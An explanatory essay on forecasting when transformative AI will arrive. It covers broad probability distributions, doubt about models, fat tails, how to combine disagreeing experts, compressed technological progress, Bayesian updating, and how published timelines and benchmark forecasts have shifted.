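Transformative AI can be likely to arrive within 20 years even if it is unlikely to arrive in any particular year. If a forecaster gives each of the next 20 years a 4% chance of being the arrival year, the chance of arrival within that period is 80%. People overlook this when they reduce a whole distribution to one date.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has published his own probability distribution for when AI might match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The mode, or most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

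Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms. The current term has 28% of the probability, the next has 35%, the one after that has 13%, and all later terms share the remaining 24%. The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that the arrival date falls outside it.

It makes sense to add up unlikely dates only if they have the same consequence for a plan. The current and next terms together have 63% of the probability, so a research programme that produces nothing until 2033 would probably be too late, even though neither term has more than half the probability on its own. The current term and the distant ones also add up to more than half, but that total is of little use because few plans suit both.

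Kokotajlo's threshold is a level of capability, while Ord treats the percentages as chances of transformative AI. If diffusion is slow, the world could take years to change after a system reaches that level, and the percentages for the early terms would be too high.

Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years away. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years. He could therefore truthfully say that AI might transform the world within a few years, and also that it will probably take longer. People who care about the danger tend to say the first, and more conservative people the second. Ord suspects that many arguments about timelines are between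 people describing different parts of similar distributions.

Such wide intervals are common. Ord cites Epoch's 2023 summary of leading timeline estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave newer figures for Kokotajlo: a 10% chance within nine months, 50% within about four years and 90% within 14 years. The middle figure may be out of date, since AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median earlier by about a year and a half. Ord considers Kokotajlo one of the forecasters most confident that AI will arrive soon, yet even in these figures the 90% date is nearly 20 times as far away as the 10% date.

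### How uncertainty about speed fills the early tail

Much of this width comes from not knowing how fast AI will improve. A progress-year is the amount of progress made in one calendar year at today's pace. Suppose transformative AI is 20 progress-years away, and a forecaster is unsure whether AI research will continue at today's pace or go faster because AI does more of the work. With invented probabilities, the possibilities are:

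| Pace compared with today | Probability | Years until arrival | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| 4 times | 20% | 5 | 30% |
| 2 times | 30% | 10 | 60% |
| The same | 40% | 20 | 100% |

The median pace is twice today's, which gives arrival in ten years. Five years has a 30% chance, though someone who hears only "ten years" will probably think it very unlikely. Neither of the two fastest paces is likely, and today's pace is the most likely of the four.

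A forecaster has to work out the arrival time for each pace before combining them, and should report the whole set of results. Using the average pace instead gives a different answer. The average pace is 2.8 times today's, and 20 progress-years at that pace take 7.1 years, but the average of the four arrival times, weighted by their probabilities, is 12.2 years. The two figures differ because arrival time is the progress needed divided by the pace. Doubling today's pace saves ten years, while going from four times today's pace to ten times saves only three.

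The example assumes that the faster pace starts immediately. If research instead continues at today's pace for five years before speeding up, 15 progress-years will remain at that point, and there is no chance of arrival within those five years. The 30% chance then applies to the first nine years. The chance of early arrival therefore depends on when the acceleration begins as well as how strong it is.

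How long the acceleration lasts also matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the most likely result is about five years of AI progress in one calendar year, after which progress levels off. In the example, one such year would bring arrival forward by only four years, from 20 years to 16, if the pace then returned to today's.

Some delays may not shrink when research goes faster. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Such a system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the work, to gain the experience a senior position requires. If this delay added three years to every row in the table, the chance of arrival within five years would fall from 30% to 10%.

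The distance is uncertain too. Ord points out that even if METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. Suppose there is a 25% chance that 10 progress-years remain, a 50% chance that 20 remain, and a 25% chance that 40 remain, regardless of the pace of progress. The chance that AI arrives within five years then rises from 30% to 32.5%. The chance of a late arrival changes more, since AI previously always arrived within 20 years and now has a 10% chance of taking 40.

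### Doubt about the model

All these calculations assume that the model is right. In 2008, Ord worked out what happens without that assumption, in a study of catastrophic risks from physics experiments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a calculated probability is really the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the event is

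P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1%. A planner is 80% confident in the model and would put the chance at 30% if the model were wrong. Her overall probability should be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.8%. Almost nine-tenths of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so lowering the model's estimate from 1% to 0.5% would only reduce the total to 6.4%.

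Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculations may contain a mistake. A forecast of AI progress might rest on the theory that more computing power keeps making AI more capable, a model that leaves out the time experiments take, and a spreadsheet with an error. If the planner thinks the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 93% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones are, she should be about 80% confident in the whole forecast.

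Their historical cases show that experts can be badly wrong even when they have strong reasons to be careful:

- In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside, and the Earth is in fact more than a hundred times older.
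- Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases when they give patients drugs.

Forecasts about AI have had similar problems. METR had to correct its method for measuring time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers found an error in the framing of a survey question, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts. Neither mistake discredits the work, but a planner who puts the chance of a serious flaw in a timeline model below 1% is probably overconfident.

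Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about a model could just as well lower a probability as raise it. But they say that doubt normally raises an extremely low estimate, because nearly any other value would be higher, and similarly lowers an extremely high one. Doubt moves an estimate toward whatever the planner would believe without the model. If the planner's model had put the chance of arrival within five years at 95%, the same doubts would have reduced it to 82%.

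They also say that the correction matters mainly for very low probabilities, since it might only change 10% to 10.001%. That is true of a physics argument with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Timeline models deserve much less trust, so the correction matters for moderate estimates too. A planner with the same doubts about a model that gave 10% should raise the estimate to 14%.

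The weakest part of the calculation is the 30% that applies if the model is wrong. If the planner replaces it with 2%, her answer falls from 6.8% to 1.2%, and with 60% it rises to 12.8%. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is usually the hardest to estimate. For AI, the planner could base it on other models, on surveys, or on how often similar technologies have arrived early. But she can't treat the failure of one model as evidence for whichever outcome she fears most.

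Critics worried that Ord and colleagues' method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The researchers reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Early transformative AI is different because it has a plausible mechanism, and companies are deliberately trying to make it work.

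Independent evidence reduces the correction. Suppose a second model also gives 1%, and the planner is also 80% confident in it. If the two models fail independently, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong, and her probability falls from 6.8% to 2.2%. But two models that use the same METR data could easily fail together, in which case the second adds little.

Extreme confidence should be hard to justify in any forecast of this kind. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same argument to courts, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on catastrophic risks. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI within three years at 0.01% makes a milder version of the same mistake, unless several independent arguments support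 the figure.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion in 2009, in work on the costs of climate change. Many quantities follow a bell curve, in which the chance of a value more than four standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 30,000. That figure assumes we know the average and the standard deviation. Someone who has to estimate both from only five observations, with no other information about them, should put the chance of a value that far above the average at about 1 in 90.

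The true spread may be much larger than it looks in a small sample, so the forecaster averages over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. The wide ones supply most of the probability of extreme values. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning extreme values become rare much more slowly than in a bell curve. More observations make the tail thinner, but the distribution never becomes a bell curve. For events without precedent, there may be very few relevant observations.

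Weitzman combined fat tails with the assumption that losses grow without limit as a catastrophe gets worse. If they grow fast enough, the expected loss can be infinite, however unlikely the worst outcomes are. A society that followed this reasoning literally would pay almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. The result requires no firm upper limit on the spread and no upper limit on the losses. Putting a large but finite value on human survival removes the infinity, though the tail can still account for most of the expected loss.

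His argument can be applied to the pace of progress, but not directly to an early arrival date, because AI can't arrive before today. Suppose that AI is 20 years away at today's pace, the pace never falls below today's, and the chance of exceeding any multiple of today's pace halves whenever the multiple doubles. There is then a 50% chance of a pace more than twice today's, a 25% chance of more than four times, and a 6% chance of more than 16 times, which would bring AI in less than 15 months. A physical limit on the speed of research, such as the time a training run takes, would rule out the highest speeds.

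The distribution of arrival dates can have a fat late tail, since transformative AI might take centuries or never arrive. Any chance that it never arrives makes the average arrival date infinite, which is a good reason for forecasters to report medians and intervals instead.

### Should a forecaster average over experts who disagree?

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines even if their own model points to a narrow range. He reasons that well-informed people disagree about when AI will arrive and nobody can tell which of them is right, so a reasonable person should spread their probability over the dates these experts find credible.

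Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ widely. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes how Erdil and another researcher reached very different conclusions from the same evidence because they weighed it differently.

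Some of this apparent disagreement comes from different thresholds. Erdil's median of 2055 to 2060 in the podcast was for American economic growth above 5% a year. Commenters on Ord's essay raised the same problem with his definition. He gives several examples of transformative change, including AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. These could happen years apart. Ord agreed, but replied that a more precise threshold would be less useful. With a threshold such as "99% of remote jobs", forecasters have to guess how hard the last 1% of jobs are, which has little to do with when society must be ready.

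People still disagree when they all answer the same question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed in 80% of attempts at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups forecast similar task lengths for the end of 2026, between three and four hours. The experts and superforecasters were only two years apart on the eight-hour question, so much of the wider dispute must be about how AI gets from such tasks to transforming the world.

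The claim that nobody can tell who is right is more doubtful. Ord says that when two experts disagree, each should expect the other to see things more clearly "half the time". This is true if nothing distinguishes them, but often something does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points to Kokotajlo's successful predictions from 2021 and to Eli Lifland's first place in a RAND forecasting programme. By contrast, Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* reports signs that the AI researchers who answered timeline surveys were not thinking very hard about the question. It would be strange to give all these people's forecasts equal weight.

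Unequal weights still leave a broad distribution. Suppose one expert puts the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 50% and another puts it at 5%. The average is 27.5% with equal weights, and 41% if the first expert gets 80% of the weight for having a much better record. To stay close to 50%, the planner would have to give the second expert almost no weight. A good record on short-run questions doesn't justify that, because the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found no relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Ord adds that economists and psychologists know things about automation and human skills that AI specialists may not, so one person is rarely the best judge of every part of the question.

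Shared sources are a more serious problem. Suppose eight forecasters extend the same trend and put the chance of arrival within five years at 50%, while two others use separate evidence and say 5%. A simple average gives 41%. But if the eight are repeating one piece of evidence, they should count as one source, and the average is 20%. Cold Takes relied heavily on reports from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. Outside experts had reviewed those reports, which makes mistakes less likely, but Cold Takes and the reports are still not two independent opinions.

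Deference has a similar effect. If experts adjust their forecasts toward each other and a planner then averages the results, some opinions count several times. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to prevent this by giving probabilities closer to their own reasoning than to the view they hold after considering other people's opinions. They said deferring to others hardly lengthened their timelines, partly because it also raised the probability of very early dates. Shared sources and deference both make experts look more unanimous than the evidence warrants, which is a good reason to distrust a simple average but not to narrow the range.

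Even when experts are independent, a planner shouldn't average their dates. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2050, the average is 2040, a year that both may consider unlikely. Ord suggests a mixture distribution, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each year. This keeps the peaks around 2030 and 2050. He thinks a mixture of 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is a reasonable choice. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal.

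A mixture gives people with extreme views a lot of influence over the tails. Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival within five years at 60%, 15% and 3%. The average is 26%. If the first expert exaggerates and says 99%, the average rises to 39%. Planners can reduce this effect by averaging differently, for example by taking the geometric mean of the odds. This method multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root, and converts the result to a probability. It gives 17% for the original forecasts.

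But the geometric method gives too much influence to people who are certain that something won't happen. If the third expert lowers their forecast from 3% to 0.03%, the ordinary average falls only from 26% to 25%, while the geometric result falls from 17% to 4%. An expert who said 0% could reduce the geometric result to zero, whatever the others forecast. The ordinary average is safer for a planner who doesn't want to overlook unlikely dates, as long as she checks whether a single person is responsible for most of the result.

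Ord's argument therefore rules out a very narrow range, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the same distribution. Two people who accept it could weight the experts differently and reach medians of 2032 and 2040. His case also has support that doesn't depend on deference, since most of the experts he cites have wide distributions themselves. A planner who trusted only Kokotajlo, for example, would still have to prepare for both 2027 and 2050.

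### What a wider distribution can't justify

Any method that widens a distribution to allow for early dates can also allow for late ones. Suppose a model puts the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 99%. A planner who is 80% confident in the model, and would otherwise put the chance at 60%, should put it at 91%. The chance that transformative AI arrives after 2060 or never then rises from 1% to 9%. People who use doubt about models as an argument for early AI therefore have to accept it as an argument for late AI too.

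Even if early dates become more likely, that doesn't make any one story about them likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors wanted their scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that they thought specific hypotheses were valuable even if a particular one was unlikely. Kokotajlo's 27% chance of top-expert AI by 2028 covers every way it could happen, with any leading company, any government response and any outcome for humanity. If paths resembling a given story made up 1% of that probability, the story would have a chance of about 0.3%.

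Ignorance doesn't justify a particular number either. Suppose we know only that transformative AI requires another 20 years of progress at today's pace, and that the actual pace will be constant, somewhere between one and ten times today's. AI will then arrive in between two and 20 years. If we treat every arrival time in that range as equally likely, the chance of arrival within five years is 17%. If we treat every pace as equally likely, it is 67%. Both methods are meant to express ignorance, but spreading probability evenly over paces concentrates it on early dates.

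Planners still have to use some number, or act as if they had one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decisions about risk often depend on imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who won't estimate the chance of early AI without proper statistics. It supports using experts' judgements about evidence, such as how fast software has improved or how long experiments take, but not inventing a probability because nobody can disprove it.

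In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns that a minister who hears "we don't know" may feel free to assume a convenient date, as long as some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't just choose the later date, because the experts' disagreement is a reason to think the volcano might erupt this year.

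## Can an outcome judged unlikely today become probable later?

A 5% estimate can be reasonable today and far too low in three years. Progress may speed up, so that an event that seemed a century away happens within a decade. Or people may learn something that makes the event look much more likely, even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. There is a mathematical limit on how often such new evidence should surprise a sensible forecaster.

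### A century of progress in a decade

Some events can happen only after further technological progress. Nobody can release an engineered virus that nobody knows how to make. For events like this, it makes sense to measure the risk per progress-year instead of per calendar year. Call this risk the hazard, h, and suppose it stays constant. If we divide a stretch of progress into many short steps, the chance of getting through each step safely is one minus h times the length of the step. Multiplying the steps together gives the chance that the event never happens, and the chance that it does happen is

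P = 1 − e^(−h × progress-years)

The table compares an ordinary decade with one that contains a hundred progress-years:

| Hazard per progress-year | Chance in an ordinary decade | Chance in a compressed decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% | 39% | 99% |

An event with a 1% hazard per progress-year has a 63% chance of happening within the next hundred progress-years. Compression doesn't change that chance, but it fits those progress-years into less calendar time. Someone who calls the event unlikely this decade but likely this century could therefore be right about the technology and still be surprised by how soon the event happens.

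MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably cause compression on this scale once it can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. They use a standard growth model:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The negative power of A means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Making technology advance ten times as fast straight away requires 21.5 times as much research effort. Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find then requires effort to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, once AI research effort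 matches human research effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

That leaves plenty of room for error, but laboratories and drug trials can't multiply like software. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold. In a footnote, they also consider a model in which extra effort brings much smaller returns, because more and more of the remaining work has to wait for experiments. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, which is still above the 15% that would be ten times the normal rate. But they concede that the case is no longer clear in this model, especially if ideas also get harder to find. Their conclusion depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and it assumes that nobody agrees to slow AI down. The decade in question also starts only after AI has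 matched human researchers, which they think is likely within 20 years.

They focus mainly on what would happen in such a decade. They expect new bioweapons, much larger nuclear arsenals, and drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. A dictator with an army of loyal robots would no longer need human soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. Countries would have to decide who owns resources in space and whether digital minds have rights. Most of these questions seem remote at today's pace, but in a compressed decade governments would face them one after another.

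To show how this might feel, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would take the same course in less time if everything sped up equally, but people would still think at their usual speed, as if they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Mistakes would be more likely, so the hazard per progress-year could rise. If haste doubled it from 1% to 2%, the chance of the event over the compressed decade would be 86%.

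Since nobody knows whether the compression will happen, a forecast should average over both cases. With a 20% chance of compression, the probability of an event with a 1% hazard is 0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 63%, or about 20%, and more than half of that comes from the compressed case. If compression clearly began, a forecaster who had allowed for it would raise her estimate from 20% to 63%, while one who had ignored it would have to raise hers from 9.5%.

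### Where the formula fails

Some hazards depend on calendar time. A decade has ten harvests in each field and two or three American presidential elections, however fast technology moves. Other hazards depend on both calendar time and technological progress. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.8% per calendar year from false alarms and political crises, plus 0.2% per progress-year from inventions such as a missile defence good enough to make a first strike tempting. The chance over an ordinary decade is still 9.5%, but a compressed decade raises it only to 24%, because most of the risk doesn't speed up. If an event requires both a new technology and a condition that depends on calendar time, it can't happen until the slower of the two arrives. For example, a coup by robot soldiers requires both the robots and somebody who wants to seize power.

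The formula also assumes that the event is possible. Atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom, might never work as its supporters hope. If an event has an even chance of being impossible and otherwise has a 2% hazard, its average hazard is 1%. Its chance of happening over an ordinary decade is 9%, almost the same as for an event with a definite 1% hazard. Over a compressed decade, its chance is 43%, compared with 63% for the event with the definite hazard.

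Progress can make us safer too. If the hazard starts at 1% but halves every 25 progress-years, the chance over a hundred progress-years is 29%, and it levels off at about 30% however long progress continues. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise for many years, but they also list defences. Ultraviolet lamps could kill germs in indoor air, governments could stockpile protective equipment, and monitoring could detect new pathogens early. If AI cuts the time needed to design a virus from years to weeks, but fitting lamps in every school still takes years, the danger could arrive well before the protection.

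Institutions might also slow down what they can't handle. During the pandemic, American rules required at least 15 days' notice before a public meeting of the committee that reviewed vaccines. The meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. That delay was harmful for a vaccine, but a similar one could be useful for a dangerous technology. Suppose governments end the compression after four years and progress returns to today's pace. The decade then contains 46 progress-years instead of 100, and an event with a 1% chance of happening in each progress-year has a 37% chance of happening within the decade. But a slowdown needs broad cooperation, because a country that ignored it could grow much faster than the others.

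### When the evidence changes

A forecast can also rise sharply without any acceleration. Suppose a planner gives a 3% probability to a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within two years. She then reads a credible report that a company has automated half of its experiments. She thinks there was a 40% chance of seeing such a report by now if the scenario is right, and a 2% chance otherwise, so the report is 20 times likelier under the scenario. Bayes' rule gives

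(0.03 × 20) / (0.03 × 20 + 0.97) = 38%

A scenario that she could have left out of her plans is now one of the main things to plan for.

This depends on the report being true. Suppose that, without a true report, there is still a 10% chance of a false one, perhaps because the company exaggerates or somebody misreads its data. The chance of seeing a report is then 46% under the scenario and about 12% otherwise. The ratio between them falls from 20 to about four, so her estimate rises only to 11%.

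The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, made an update like this in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model simulates many futures under different assumptions. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

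They then applied Bayes' rule by computer, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In half of those futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by about February 2027. By their definition, this is when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After considering other methods, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or in mid-2028, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

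This evidence is far from certain. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to three times, and at the bottom of that range AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. The simulated futures that passed the filter were also extreme cases from a model that had just failed to predict the present, and Lifland and colleagues don't know exactly where it went wrong. The new evidence is still a good reason to take a date in 2027 much more seriously, but the filtered model gives little support for choosing February in particular.

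### How often should an estimate jump?

A coherent forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise. If she did, she should raise it now. This puts a limit on how often low estimates can become high ones. If p is her current probability for an event, the chance that her estimate ever reaches some higher level b is at most

p / b

If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent and she puts an outcome at 5% today, Ville's inequality implies that there is at most a 10% chance she will ever put it at 50%.

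Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 1,000 unrelated outcomes. If her estimates are sound, about 50 will happen. Outcomes that she later raises to 50% should happen at least half the time. If 200 rose that high, about 100 would happen, twice as many as her original estimates allow. So no more than about 100 can reach 50%. At least 50 should, because the outcomes that happen end at 100%.

Strong evidence for an unlikely scenario therefore has to be rare. In the example with the company's experiments, the planner should have expected to see a true report of that kind only about 3% of the time. An outcome that has a 4% probability under a sound model should later reach 50% at most 8% of the time. The AI Futures Project's surprise in November could happen to a good forecaster, but it shouldn't happen often. If someone's 5% estimates keep rising past 50%, the original estimates were too low.

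The limit applies to a single event. A planner who follows many fringe scenarios should expect some of them to come true. With 20 unrelated scenarios at 5% each, the chance that at least one happens is 64%. If the 20 are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, such as 20 ranges of arrival dates, one is certain to happen. If they all depend on the same cause, such as a fast takeoff, the chance could be as low as 5%. When a strange forecast comes true, that alone doesn't show that people should have believed it. We also need to know how many other forecasts the same person made, and how many other people were making strange forecasts.

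### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI a long way since 2020, mostly towards the present. The table gives their median dates:

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines better at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) | 13 years earlier |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) | 48 years earlier |
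| Metaculus: first general AI system | about 2070 (2020) | mid-2030 (February 2025) | about 40 years earlier |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | mid-2030 (February 2025) | October 2032 (July 2026) | about 2 years later |

The figures for AI researchers come from surveys by Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a question's wording shifts answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first median moved between the two surveys. But a constant wording bias would have affected both surveys, so it casts more doubt on the dates than on the change. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys is a more likely explanation for the change. Sarma and colleagues also argue that the trend is more credible because surveys, forecasting sites and models all show it. But the people behind all three saw the same chatbots and read each other's forecasts,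 so the methods are not independent.

Most recently, the Metaculus median has moved in the other direction, toward a later date. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives a median of 2033 for early 2026, and Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in July. We should expect part of this shift simply because time has passed without AGI. If AGI always had a 5% chance of arriving within the next year, the median would always be about 14 years away, so the date would move a year later every year. The Metaculus date moved by more than two years in 17 months, so the forecasters had also come to expect slightly slower progress. The crowd's membership also changes over time, so Ville's limit doesn't apply to its forecasts.

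Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, noticed that the meaning of a long timeline had changed. In an April essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, she recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. In 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance by 2036. By the time Ord wrote his essay on broad timelines for Forethought, his example of a long timeline was Erdil's median of 2045.

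An AI timeline that one community no longer considers fringe can remain fringe in another. A reader commenting on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their job, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have kept up with AI, but people who work on AI may also underestimate how hard physics is.

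Benchmark forecasts provide a better test, because the results are known within a few years. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well AI would do on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI achieved, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter on the article pointed out that this score means five problems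 out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added just two to the total, a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

The panel's spring 2026 forecast of three- to four-hour tasks by the end of the year also soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. But the panel's views on AI's wider importance changed only slightly. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where electricity is an eight, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

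Forecasts may have been furthest off in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one. Mathematicians may take several years to confirm the result. If it stands, it came almost three decades before the survey's median date.

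Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Looking back over 18 months of forecasts, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. He also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

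People who followed AI closely erred less consistently in one direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey on AI in 2025, run by AI Digest, that was meant to help track whether the world was heading towards something like *AI 2027*. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

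The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for a Japanese technology site, reports that the project's December 2025 model put AI's arrival about four years later than its previous model did. Its central dates were May 2031 for AI that could develop software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again in the spring. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the project's timelines as only slightly shorter than before and its forecasters as somewhat more confident. The jump to 2027 came three months later.

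### Overconfidence or ordinary learning?

A coherent forecaster can make a long run of changes in one direction, though this looks suspicious because she can't predict which way she will move next. Suppose that AI is coming soon, and that each new piece of evidence has a two-thirds chance of pointing that way, compared with one-third if AI weren't coming soon. A forecaster who starts at 5% and updates perfectly will mostly revise upwards, and will typically need about 13 pieces of evidence to reach 50%. Someone watching her might accuse her of always being behind, although 5% was a reasonable place to start.

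To tell the two apart, we need to know how much probability people gave in advance to what later happened, over many separate questions. The superforecasters' three benchmark estimates from 2022 multiply to about 0.13%, which would be strong evidence of overconfidence if the questions were unrelated. But better language models caused all three results, so they were closer to a single surprise, and their joint probability could have been as high as 7%. The experts' estimates were higher and give little sign of overconfidence. The many misses on benchmarks since then also have a common cause. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible but made him wrong on several questions at once when the faster trend continued. He had corrected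 this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

The panel's record is harder to excuse because it repeated a known error. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Its panel did so again two months later, and probably again the following spring. Repeating a known error is better evidence of bias than making a large error that nobody could have foreseen. The bias here seems to be that people adjust too slowly to a faster trend.

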